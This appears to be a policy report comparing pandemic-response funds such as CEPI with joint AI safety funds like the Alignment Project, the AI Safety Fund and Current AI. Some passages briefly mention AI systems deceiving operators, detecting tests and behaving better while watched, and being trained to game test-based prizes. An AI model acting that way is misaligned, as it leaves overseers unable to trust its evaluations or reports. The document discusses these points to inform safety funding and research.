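| End of May | UN emergency fund | Up to $60 million |
| 2 June | Pandemic Fund | Up to $220.6 million |
| First week of June | CEPI | More than $60 million |
| By 5 June | Gavi | $50 million |
| 18 June | US CDC | $107 million, including work in the United States |
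| 21 July | African Development Bank | $13 million |

The Gates Foundation's $15 million gift was small but early. By 18 June donors had pledged $910 million, but the affected countries had received less than $90 million. The gift was under 2% of the amount pledged but equal to at least a sixth of the amount received. If the foundation paid promptly, its money probably mattered more in those first weeks than its share of the pledges suggests. However, the gift came only about nine days before the Pandemic Fund's announcement, and the UN acted at almost the same time.

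In November, Gates and Wellcome also added money to a call for research proposals from Global Health EDCTP3, an EU partnership that funds clinical research in Africa. By then the outbreak was six months old, so this money is more likely to help with later studies than with the early response.

Foundations also contributed indirectly through CEPI. CEPI paid for part of its Bundibugyo work from core funds, about 19% of which had come from foundations and other private donors for the current period. This money was especially useful because it was available before anyone knew there would be an outbreak. The European Commission and the US State Department paid for other parts of the programme, although the United States had made no new pledge in CEPI's main fundraising round. By the end of November, South Korea, Italy and the Fund for Science and Technology, an American foundation, had also contributed.

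### Slow pledges and borrowed preparedness

The most common criticism of the wider response is that donors were slow to pay the money they had quickly promised. By the June figures, which came from an Africa CDC official, donors had paid less than 10% of their pledges a month after WHO declared the emergency. Pledges later grew much larger. In September, Africa CDC announced that a meeting of the G20 and other countries had mobilised $2.9 billion, and it asked for "full transparency and traceability of every dollar."

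A second criticism is that emergency money is replacing preparedness. Wellcome's chief executive, John-Arne Røttingen, who was CEPI's first interim head, made a version of this argument in the *Lancet* with the head of Africa CDC and others. A summary in allAfrica's *Emergency Funding Alone Is Insufficient to End Bundibugyo Virus* (2026) describes slow funding that is "heavily dependent on emergency mobilisation" and the lack of a reliable system for making and stockpiling tests, treatments and vaccines before a crisis.

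The Pandemic Fund's package partly illustrates the point. A country that moves its grant into an Ebola response may have to postpone the laboratory or training programme it had planned. The harm is probably modest when the redirected money still goes to surveillance and laboratories, as the board intended. The harm would be larger if the fund never replaced the money, and the fund made no commitment to do so in its June announcement.

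Late funding is a related problem. At a meeting in Bangkok in October, governments and development banks noted that many sources of money become available only after someone formally declares a crisis (WHO's *Financing medical countermeasures during health emergencies* (2026)). The Pandemic Fund's board also acted after WHO's declaration, when the virus had already been spreading for weeks.

### The Day Zero proposal

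The World Bank has proposed a Day Zero Financing Framework to make some money available earlier. It would let countries use Bank loans to order vaccines and treatments before regulators approve them, a kind of lending that development banks currently restrict. The Center for Global Development's *Getting the World Bank's New At-Risk Financing Plans Across the Finish Line* attributes 60–75% of the delay in low- and middle-income countries' COVID-19 vaccine deliveries to these countries signing purchase agreements later than rich countries did.

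The Center's version would work roughly as follows:

1. A panel of health and economic experts compares the cost of ordering each candidate early with its chance of success and the benefit of getting it sooner.
2. Countries commit part of the money they can already borrow from the Bank, and the Bank combines their orders.
3. UNICEF or a regional body signs the contracts with manufacturers.
4. Countries that order early get priority, and keep their access to free or subsidised doses.

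The fourth step addresses free riding. Without it, a poor country could sensibly wait for donated vaccines instead of borrowing to order its own.

The riskiest option is for the Bank to buy doses itself before countries place orders. If a vaccine costs $10 a course and has a one in four chance of success, each usable course costs $40 on average. The Center estimates that $2.5 billion would buy 64 million courses after allowing for failures, or about $39 each. That would cover about 5% of people in the poorest borrowing countries. The Center suggests capping the Bank's unprotected losses relative to its profits, which average about $1.5 billion a year.

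Britain supports the framework, according to Newsroom America's *UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI* (2026). The Center wanted the Bank's board to approve it before the October annual meetings in Bangkok, but it is unclear whether the board has done so. Health grants are shrinking and development banks are taking over more of the financing, but loans are a poor way to pay for something that mostly protects other countries. *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) quotes critics who warn that poor countries are exchanging grants for debt.

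Day Zero would probably have made only a modest difference to the Bundibugyo outbreak. There was no suitable vaccine to order in May, and by November there were 620,000 doses but no evidence that they worked. The proposal is better suited to a pandemic like COVID-19, in which rich countries buy up the early supply.

### Conflict, aid cuts and the funds' own part

Conflict explains some of what went wrong. Ituri and Nord Kivu, two eastern provinces with long-running violence, still account for more than 90% of new cases. Health workers have been following up 79–84% of known contacts each week, against a target of 95%, and the lowest rates are in Nord Kivu. WHO blames the shortfall on insecurity, displacement, fear in the community, and shortages of money and transport. Poor contact tracing also makes the Tumaini vaccine trial harder, because it recruits the contacts of confirmed patients.

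But conflict alone can't explain how fast the outbreak has grown. The DRC's Ebola epidemic of 2018–2020 was in the same two provinces, also amid violence, and took nearly two years to reach 3,317 confirmed cases. The present outbreak passed that number in 11 weeks. One major difference is that responders in 2018 had a vaccine against the Zaire strain and began using it within days. Late detection and smaller aid budgets may also account for part of the gap, and a single comparison can't separate the effects of these factors.

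The effect of aid cuts is the hardest factor to measure. The cuts plausibly contributed to the shortages of staff and transport, and they made it harder for both funds to raise money. CEPI raised only about 60% of its target for 2022–2026, so its donors share responsibility for the diseases it left out. But CEPI could still have afforded the roughly $20 million for an early Bundibugyo vaccine. A candidate that had finished phase 1 before May could have been ready to enter an efficacy trial as soon as the trial was ready to start.

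## Joint funds that already pay for AI safety work

AI safety's closest equivalent to CEPI is the Alignment Project, a research programme that the British government leads and foundations and companies help fund. By August 2026 it had awarded over £27 million (about $36 million), less than a tenth of what CEPI launched with. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and private donors set up in late 2023, has over $10 million and no government money. Current AI, launched at a summit in Paris in February 2025, has $400 million from governments, foundations and companies, but mostly pays for work other than AI safety.

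AI safety here means research on making AI systems behave as intended and tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Current AI, one of the three funds, works on public-interest AI, meaning data and tools that anyone can use. It accounts for about 90% of the money the three have announced, so their combined total is much larger than the joint funding for safety.

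| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | Current AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | July 2025 | Late 2023 | February 2025 |
| Led by | UK AI Security Institute | Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies | France, with foundations and companies |
| Money announced | Over £27 million (about $36 million) | Over $10 million | $400 million |
| Government funders | United Kingdom, Canada, Australia | None | France, Germany, Finland, Chile, Nigeria |
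| Foundations and donors | Schmidt Sciences and others | McGovern, Packard, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn | MacArthur, McGovern, AI Collaborative |
| Company funders | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Google, Salesforce |
| Split between the three groups | Known only in part | Unclear | Unclear |
| Who chooses grants | Expert panel and selection board; funders can also apply their own criteria | An independent administrator at first, the Forum since June 2025 | Unclear |
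| Main work | Research on alignment and control | Tests for dangerous abilities | Open data and tools |
| Paid out | Unclear | Unclear; two rounds awarded | Had only just started by summer 2026 |
| Outside evaluation | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |

### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, made grants by itself before it looked for partners. Its first scheme selected 20 projects on risks to systems such as financial markets and energy grids, according to AISI's *Grants*. A second scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 and offered up to £200,000 per project.

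The Alignment Project followed that July with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists nine partners, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders, the AI company Anthropic, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Amazon Web Services promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits for researchers.

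In February 2026 the total rose by £12 million to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the increase, but gives no figure for Microsoft. Australia's AI safety institute and several smaller private funders joined at the same time.

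Few of the other amounts are public. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, committed $1 million, which is a little over £500,000 if those are Canadian dollars. If the £27 million includes AWS's credits, OpenAI and AWS together could account for up to £10.6 million of it, or 39%. Credits cost AWS less to provide than their face value. Neither the British government's share nor the foundations' appears to have been published, so outsiders can't tell whether the government, which leads the project, also pays for most of it.

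### A looser arrangement than CEPI

CEPI and the Pandemic Fund each pool their money under one board, but the Alignment Project does so only partly. A British minister called it a "funding consortium" in Parliament in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the funding terms in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). A university signs its grant agreement with "the funder(s)", which could be one partner or several. Some funders accept applications from companies. A company may get venture capital in exchange for equity, while universities and charities get ordinary grants. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funds directly and 6 to 24 months for projects in general. The shorter limit may reflect the government's yearly budgets.

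Canada's contribution is the clearest example of a partner keeping control of its own money. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects will each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The first-year grants total $660,000, so the other $340,000 is presumably for computing or extensions. Canada's AI minister presented the spending partly as a way of building "long-term economic resilience".

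Governments find it easier to justify research spending at home, and other countries can still use the results if the researchers publish them. However, money that has to stay in Canada can't go to a better proposal from elsewhere. This hardly matters with four grants, but if every government restricted its money this way, the Alignment Project would be little more than a shared application process for separate national schemes.

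### How the Alignment Project chooses its grants

The clarifications and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describe the process:

1. Researchers submit a short proposal. AISI checks that they are eligible, and its "research sponsors" judge the proposal on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team.
2. Each shortlisted applicant spends three or four weeks improving the proposal with a sponsor.
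3. A panel that excludes the sponsors assesses the full proposals.
4. Each funder may also review and score them by its own criteria.
5. A selection board makes the final decisions.

Keeping the sponsors off the panel is sensible, because people who have spent weeks improving a proposal tend to want it to win. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still strongly influences which proposals reach the panel. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 42 countries and only 101 went forward. Of those, 60 received grants, so the first cut removed far more proposals than the panel and board did.

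AISI also wrote the list of research questions. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that the list is more detailed in areas where AISI's teams and collaborators have worked. One of these areas is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check, for example by having two systems argue opposite sides. AISI welcomed proposals outside the list and planned to expand the less detailed areas later.

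### What the Alignment Project pays for

All of the project's intended work is AI safety. It covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out harmful actions even when they attempt them, which researchers usually call control, and how to design systems that don't attempt them, which is alignment in the narrower sense.

Most of the work AISI and CIFAR have described is early research, some of it quite theoretical:

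- **Scientist AI.** LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk of deception.
- **Rules and incentives.** The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences, and whether making it deliberately forget things could shape its behaviour.
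- **Predictable training.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might be able to steer training towards safer results.
- **Rare failures.** Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is adapting statistical methods for estimating very small failure rates.

Jiang's project addresses a practical problem for anyone testing a model. If a model fails dangerously once in a million uses, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of finding even one failure:

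1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

A good result from those tests would therefore reveal very little about whether the model is safe for millions of users.

Some of the other projects are further from immediate use. Another Canadian grant pays for simulated particle-physics data. Researchers know the correct answers for this data in advance, so they can use it to study how models learn. This basic research on AI could help make models more capable as well as safer.

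The extra money in 2026 probably paid for research that would otherwise have gone without a grant. Spread across 60 projects, £27 million averages £450,000 each. At that average, the original £15 million would have covered about 33 projects, and OpenAI's £5.6 million about 12. These are rough estimates because grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and the total may include computing credits.

This is better evidence of additionality than the Pandemic Fund has for its 7 to 1 ratio, because AISI already had a list of proposals it had reviewed. The evidence is still incomplete, because OpenAI might have spent the same money on outside safety research in some other way.

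### No second round in 2026

When the government announced the first grants in February 2026, it promised to open a second round that summer. By August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had changed its plans, and it now tells applicants in *The Alignment Project* that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI still expects to offer other academic grants.

The cancelled or delayed round is a weakness because AISI designed the Alignment Project partly to attract people from other fields, such as economics and cognitive science, who need some reason to believe there will be money for a second project. CEPI can plan in five-year periods, while the Alignment Project has had one round of grants and has announced no date for another.

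It is too early to judge the research. AISI requires a final report from every project, and its staff will check whether the project delivered what it promised. This check will not show whether the grants made AI safer. An outside evaluator could learn more by following the roughly 40 shortlisted proposals that were not funded. If most of them found money elsewhere and produced similar results, the fund added less than its total funding suggests.

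### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced AI models. That autumn, the four companies launched the AI Safety Fund with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to the launch announcement, reprinted in AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024), the initial funding was over $10 million, with more expected.

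Little more money seems to have reached the AI Safety Fund. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* still described the fund as having "over $10 million". It is unclear how much of this came from companies and how much from the private donors. No government contributes, so it is not a joint fund in the sense that CEPI is, but it is a useful comparison because several of the same companies also support the Alignment Project.

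The fund has made two rounds of grants. The second concentrated on cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Applications closed in January 2025, and the Forum announced the winners, chosen from over 100 proposals, that December. Eleven months is a long wait in a field where a new model can make a test outdated in that time. A change of administrator partway through probably caused some of the delay.

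Both funds clearly pay for AI safety work, but the AI Safety Fund mainly supports research into what existing models can do, while the Alignment Project mainly supports research into making future models behave better. Tests of existing models are usually quicker to build and easier to judge than methods for improving future ones.

They have also produced the clearest published results of the three arrangements. By June 2025, grantees had completed two sets of biological tests, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. One is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. It helps developers and regulators judge whether a model could assist someone with dangerous work on viruses. The other covers bacterial threats. Tests like these are close to a public good, since several developers can use the same one and compare results.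 But a test doesn't reduce the danger it measures, so its value depends on what developers do when a model scores highly.

The fund may be near its end. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes plans to spend "the remaining funds" on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security research. There is no sign of a new fundraising round.

### Current AI

Current AI is a much larger foundation with a different purpose, which is to support AI "public goods". France, technology companies and philanthropic groups endowed it, according to Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*. Current AI's launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists the French government and AI Collaborative, a philanthropic initiative, as the leading investors. Google, Salesforce, the MacArthur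 Foundation and the McGovern Foundation also contributed. *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* adds the governments of Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria.

The MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* gives a target of $2.5 billion over five years, so the $400 million at launch was 16% of the goal. There appears to be no public breakdown of the $400 million by funder, and it is unclear how much of it has been received in cash.

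Current AI pays for open-source tools and for access to datasets, for example in health care and the media. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* illustrates the aim with a farmer in rural India who wants to identify a plant disease but doesn't speak English. A company may see little profit in serving this farmer well, a market failure much like the one that left Lassa fever without a vaccine. But solving it would do little to stop an advanced AI system from deceiving its operators.

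Current AI's work overlaps somewhat with AI safety. It also promotes transparency and accountability, and open tools for inspecting models could help safety researchers. But openness can make safety harder, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Without a list of grants by purpose, it is reasonable to assume that only a small part of the $400 million will pay for safety work.

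Current AI has also been slow to start. It had only just begun spending by summer 2026, well over a year after its launch, so only its plans can be evaluated so far. The Pandemic Fund was similarly slow to make its first transfers.

### Governments led, and private money joined

The state broadly led the Alignment Project and private funders joined it, though they were already involved at the public launch. AISI had previously run grant schemes by itself, and it organised the competition. But five of the nine partners named in July 2025 were companies, foundations or private investment funds. We can't tell whether the government attracted them or waited until it had their support, because we don't know who promised money first.

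The evidence is much better for OpenAI, which joined seven months later. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company chose AISI because the institute had an established coalition, a grant process "already in motion" and many expert-reviewed proposals. This reason fits the timing, though companies like to give flattering reasons for their donations. CEPI's early history lacks this kind of statement.

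OpenAI's explanation suggests a practical advantage of a government going first. AISI had already attracted and sorted through 800 applications, so OpenAI could fund research without building its own programme. A foundation could also have gathered and sorted the applications. Australia's public institute then joined at the same time as OpenAI and Microsoft.

Companies and private donors started the AI Safety Fund, and no government has joined in the three years since. Governments may not have wanted to put public money into a fund associated with companies they might regulate. Britain also had an alternative in its own AI safety institute, which it set up at about the same time.

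France and the philanthropic funders announced their funding for Current AI together, much as CEPI's five funders did in 2017. The Next Web says the French government "seeded" the organisation, a role usually associated with foundations. None of the three is a clear example of foundations starting a fund that governments later took over.

### What company funders can influence

A company that helps pay for safety research could steer it away from the company's own weaknesses, or towards problems the company would have had to solve anyway. It could also delay results that make its products look bad. The risk comes from letting the funder decide which questions researchers ask or which answers they publish. Research on a funder's products is not a problem in itself, since outsiders need to test the most widely used models.

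The Alignment Project's main safeguard is that a government body, AISI, runs the competition. AISI takes conflicts of interest into account from the first review, and an expert panel assesses the full proposals. OpenAI said its money would not "influence the existing process" and would only allow more vetted projects to get funding. This is more believable because reviewers had assessed the proposals before OpenAI announced its contribution.

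That protection is weaker for Anthropic, which has been a partner since the start. Anthropic's support includes computing resources, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. If these include free use of its models, researchers will have a reason to study Anthropic's systems instead of a competitor's, even if nobody at the company expresses a preference.

The rules also leave funders some room to influence the research. Each funder can score proposals by its own criteria. AISI has told applicants that limits on publication will depend on the funding source and the type of project, and advised them to clarify any requirements with their funder before releasing results. Such limits can be reasonable, for instance when a paper would explain how to defeat a model's safeguards. But funders may also be able to use them to withhold embarrassing findings, and deciding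 the limits case by case makes it hard for outsiders to tell why something was withheld.

Researchers funded by the Alignment Project keep the rights to what they invent, but they give the project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. This licence is more open-ended than the emergency licences CEPI seeks from vaccine companies, and it could help a good safety method spread to every developer. It is unclear whether the companies that fund the project can use the licence directly, because the project is a coalition and the published answers don't name the organisation that would hold it.

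Three members of the advisory board also have possible conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which received one of the first grants. The advisers guide the project's overall direction, and nothing suggests that Bengio took part in the decision on LawZero. The grant is also mild evidence that companies don't control the project, since LawZero is developing an alternative to the kind of AI agent that several of the funders sell.

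AISI isn't fully neutral either. The government's launch announcement called lack of trust one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and presented alignment research as a way to maintain Britain's "competitive edge". A government that wants AI companies to invest in the country has some reason to avoid offending them. AISI is still more independent of the companies than an organisation they founded.

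The AI Safety Fund's safeguards have weakened. The companies originally left grantmaking to the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that administered the fund independently, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. An association of AI companies therefore oversees grants for testing AI companies' products. The Forum calls its review "rigorous", but it is unclear whether employees of member companies take part.

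There is no evidence that the companies have misused this position. The published biological tests address a danger that the funders' own models might pose, and an independent funder would probably have wanted them too. Neither safety fund has publicly faced the harder case of research that threatens a company's profits, such as evidence that a popular product should not be on sale.

Current AI's conflict of interest is mainly commercial. Google sells AI services and is helping to fund a free public alternative to them. It could gain from the open datasets, but it would lose if a public model were good enough to replace its own. Current AI's rules for handling this conflict matter more now that it has begun to spend.

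Companies are also making much larger contributions outside these funds. In October 2026 Britain announced a biosecurity laboratory to which OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*. This is more than seven times the Alignment Project's total, though the "resources" may be more computing and model access than cash. At that scale, a public institution could come to depend on the companies whose products it has to assess. Publishing who paid for each project, and any limits on what its researchers can release, would make that dependence easier to see.

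## Whether the model fits AI safety

A fund like CEPI or the Pandemic Fund would suit part of AI safety work. It would suit research that produces a method or test anyone can use, and help for governments that can't yet respond to AI incidents. It would do much less where researchers need access to secret models, or where developers know how to prevent a harm but have little reason to bother. The case for such a fund depends on five premises:

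1. Some AI safety work is a global public good.
2. That work is underfunded.
3. Foundations can start a fund that governments will then carry.
4. Pooled grants can buy what is missing.
5. Developers and governments will use the results.

The evidence is strongest that some AI safety work is a public good, and weakest that governments will take over the funding from foundations, because neither CEPI nor the existing AI funds clearly developed that way.

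### Which safety work is a public good

A published method for stopping a model from deceiving its users is a clear public good, because one developer's use doesn't limit anyone else's and nobody can prevent others from using it. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that a group of scientists meeting in Venice in 2024 called on the world to "recognize AI safety as a global public good".

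*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of that claim. Its lead authors work at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and their co-authors include researchers in Beijing and Shanghai. They conclude that the label fits the knowledge safety research produces much better than the resources that research uses. Two projects can use the same published result, but not the same hour of an engineer's time. The paper does not recommend a fund or any other particular policy.

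Blomquist and colleagues use Hirshleifer's types of good. Their best-shot examples include formal verification, which is mathematically proving that a system meets its specification. They treat shared safety standards as a product of everyone's combined effort, and basic monitoring in every country as a weakest-link good. The table extends their scheme to more kinds of work.

| Work | Closest type | What would fit |
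|---|---|---|
| Published methods for aligning or controlling models | Best-shot | Research grants to the strongest teams, as at CEPI |
| Test designs | Best-shot, but each test goes out of date | The same, with steady money for replacements |
| Safety standards and incident reports | Summation | Mainly reporting rules, with a small shared staff |
| Each country's ability to test models and handle incidents | Loosely weakest-link | Grants to the least prepared governments, as at the Pandemic Fund |
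| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Weakest-link | Law, with grants for small suppliers |
| Research on unreleased models | Neither, because the developer controls access | Law or access agreements |

Screening DNA orders is the clearest weakest-link case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends it as a defence against AI-assisted biological weapons. If nine suppliers refuse a suspicious order and a tenth accepts it, the nine refusals achieve very little. A grant could buy screening software for a small supplier, but only a law would make an unwilling supplier screen its orders.

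The model suits national testing less well. Most countries use the same few AI models, so one careful test in London or Singapore gives a government in Lagos most of what it needs to know about whether a model could help to build a weapon. But each country needs its own team to respond when an AI-assisted attack shuts down its hospitals, and testers who speak its languages. It also needs some ability to supervise developers who move there to escape stricter rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". This favours a few regional testing centres and an incident team in each country over a full testing institute everywhere. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) similarly proposes shared scientific capacity and a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models.

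Access to an unreleased model is what economists call a club good, like a satellite network. The developer can add another tester at little extra cost, but it decides who gets in, and a large grant does not change that decision.

### How much money is missing

Estimates of epidemic losses draw on centuries of records. AI safety has no comparable records, so nobody can calculate a similar yearly loss for AI or a budget based on it.

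The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund have together announced about $46 million. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* projects that this year's AI investment will exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy, which implies at least $400 billion. Their $46 million is about 0.01% of that. That share exaggerates the shortage because it leaves out what companies and governments spend independently on safety, which is probably many times what the two funds have announced.

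The Alignment Project's applications give a more direct measure of unmet demand. At its average grant, the 41 shortlisted proposals it did not fund would have cost about £18 million ($25 million), far less than the hundreds of millions that a CEPI-sized fund would raise. Applicants tailor their proposals to the money on offer, so a bigger fund with longer grants would attract bigger projects. Even so, a lack of capable researchers could limit the work before a lack of money does.

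The strongest objection to this premise is that AI companies are rich and have their own reasons to pay for safety. For example, a company loses customers if its model deletes their files. Vaccine makers neglected Lassa fever because they saw no market, whereas AI companies have a large market and create the risk themselves. Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety a global public good could blur the responsibility of the leading developers and states. Taxpayers and foundations might then pay for precautions that the companies have a duty to take.

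A levy would place the cost on those who create the risk, and the rate could be tiny. A 0.025% levy on $400 billion of investment would raise $100 million a year. A legal duty to test models before release would also make developers pay for their own precautions.

The best reply is that a company's incentives cover only part of the harm. It can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage its model does, and it gains nothing when a rival's model becomes safer. A legal duty makes each company check its own products but gives no one a reason to develop methods for the whole industry. A levy would raise money for those methods, but someone would still have to choose the projects, and a joint fund could do that. Until the countries where the companies are based pass a law to impose the levy, voluntary funding is the realistic alternative, though a second-best one.

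Blomquist and colleagues also suggest that one powerful state might gain enough from safety to pay for it alone. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member a "privileged group". For the United States or China, $100 million a year would be trivial, so the cost can't be what stops them. However, a state that pays alone can choose research that suits its own needs and keep the most useful results, so a joint fund with a publication rule would be worth more to everyone else.

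### Whether governments would carry the fund

It would be safer to assume that governments and foundations can start a fund together, and that the foundations' share may then fall slowly. The history of the health funds gives little support to the idea that foundations start a fund and governments take it over, and no government has joined the AI Safety Fund.

Rivalry between states makes this even harder than it was for vaccines. No country gains a military advantage by leaving Lassa fever to others, but a government may fear that while it pays for AI safety, its rival will spend its money on more powerful systems. Blomquist and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side ends up worse off than if both had paid for safety.

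The United States, the largest potential donor, is also hostile to this kind of institution. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, it opposed all multilateral initiatives on AI governance, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. China is building institutions of its own. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, agreed to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)). It will be headquartered in Shanghai, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency, links it to making AI "an international public good". Countries could easily split into two groups with separate funds.

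Changes of government are a further risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, argues that safety cooperation needs commitment over years or decades, but that new leaders often put competitiveness first.

The best reply is that a fund doesn't need every country to pay. In the ten-country example, four paying countries were enough to make the vaccine worth buying. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that advanced countries outside the main rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs", and Norway played roughly that role for CEPI. Britain, Canada and Australia already do something similar through the Alignment Project. If the fund publishes its results, American and Chinese developers can use them whether or not their governments pay.

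Rivals also agree on more than their diplomacy suggests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, describes research on managing AI's risks as often an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that all 193 UN member states took part in a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. But agreeing on a list of research topics does not require anyone to commit money, and none of this shows that the same countries would pay into a shared fund.

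### What grants can buy

Funders can pay for researchers' time and computing, but they cannot buy the access to the internals of a company's newest model that some safety research needs. CEPI had a milder version of this problem when it got its weakest terms from the strongest vaccine companies. A leading AI developer has even less need for a grant of a few million dollars.

Still, much of the work can go ahead without the newest models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a study of possible international bodies, points out that researchers can design tests and look for weaknesses through the same online interface that customers use. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but it may not require the latest ones. Models whose weights anyone can download are close enough to the best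 closed models for most early research. They are now 3 to 12 months behind, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

A downloaded model is not enough for studying how the leading companies work. For example, developers increasingly use AI systems internally to supervise other AI systems, including in safety tests, and outsiders can't check those arrangements without access to the company. A law guaranteeing that access would help this research more than any grant.

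A different objection is that some safety research also speeds up AI. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for understanding a model may help its developers to make it more powerful. They list some work that is easy to separate from progress in capabilities:

- tools that detect harmful content
- test protocols
- plans for responding to incidents
- shutdown mechanisms and access controls

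Alignment research, reliability and scalable oversight are harder to separate. This is awkward for the Alignment Project, which mainly supports work of this kind.

A fund can reduce the problem by checking who else would pay for a project. For example, unreliability is one of the main obstacles to selling AI agents, so companies already have a commercial reason to fix it. A project that would clearly improve a product is more likely to speed up AI and less likely to need charitable money, and both are reasons to reject it. This test will miss some basic research whose commercial uses nobody foresees.

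Vaccines also have a clear endpoint that AI safety lacks. Regulators license vaccines after trials, and CEPI can count the licences, but no regulator can yet certify that a model is aligned. Test results may also mislead, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Pull funding, which pays for results, would be especially risky here because a large prize for passing a test would reward developers for training models to pass it.

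A safety fund could address this by paying for narrower results, much as CEPI judged its early projects on milestones short of a licence. The fund might require a method to work on several different models, then withstand three months of attacks by a team paid more if it breaks the method. Passing would not prove that the method is safe on future models, but it would be a reasonable basis for a second grant.

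Finally, five years is a long time in AI. The first Singapore meeting on research priorities was in April 2025, and by July 2026 the revised agenda had added a fourth main area, society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, because prevention alone was proving insufficient. At that pace, the priorities would change about four times in five years.

This objection is mistaken because the period for raising money can differ from the period for spending it. CEPI raises money for five-year periods, but it responded to COVID-19 within weeks because it already had the money. A safety fund could raise money for five years and award it in grants of six to twelve months. That would also avoid a gap like the one after the Alignment Project's first round. Slow committees are a separate problem, and the fund would have to make decisions within weeks.

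### Whether anyone would use the results

People in an outbreak want a working vaccine, but an AI developer may not want a safety method that makes its model slower, more expensive or less compliant. This is already a problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

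The same document describes the science of preventing AI-generated abuse images as comparatively mature. Progress depends on adoption, shared standards, and safeguards that users can't easily remove. Another $50 million for detection research would probably help less than a rule requiring developers to use the detectors they have.

This premise is therefore true only for some work. Developers will readily adopt a method that costs them almost nothing, so grants can usefully make good methods cheaper. A public test also gives regulators and customers something specific to demand. If no rule requires adoption and no cheap method exists, a fund can produce excellent research that goes unused.

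CEPI can at least bargain over access to a vaccine before it pays the developer. But an AI safety fund would usually pay a university, and the AI company that needs to change its behaviour would not be a party to the contract.

### Proposals that borrow from global health

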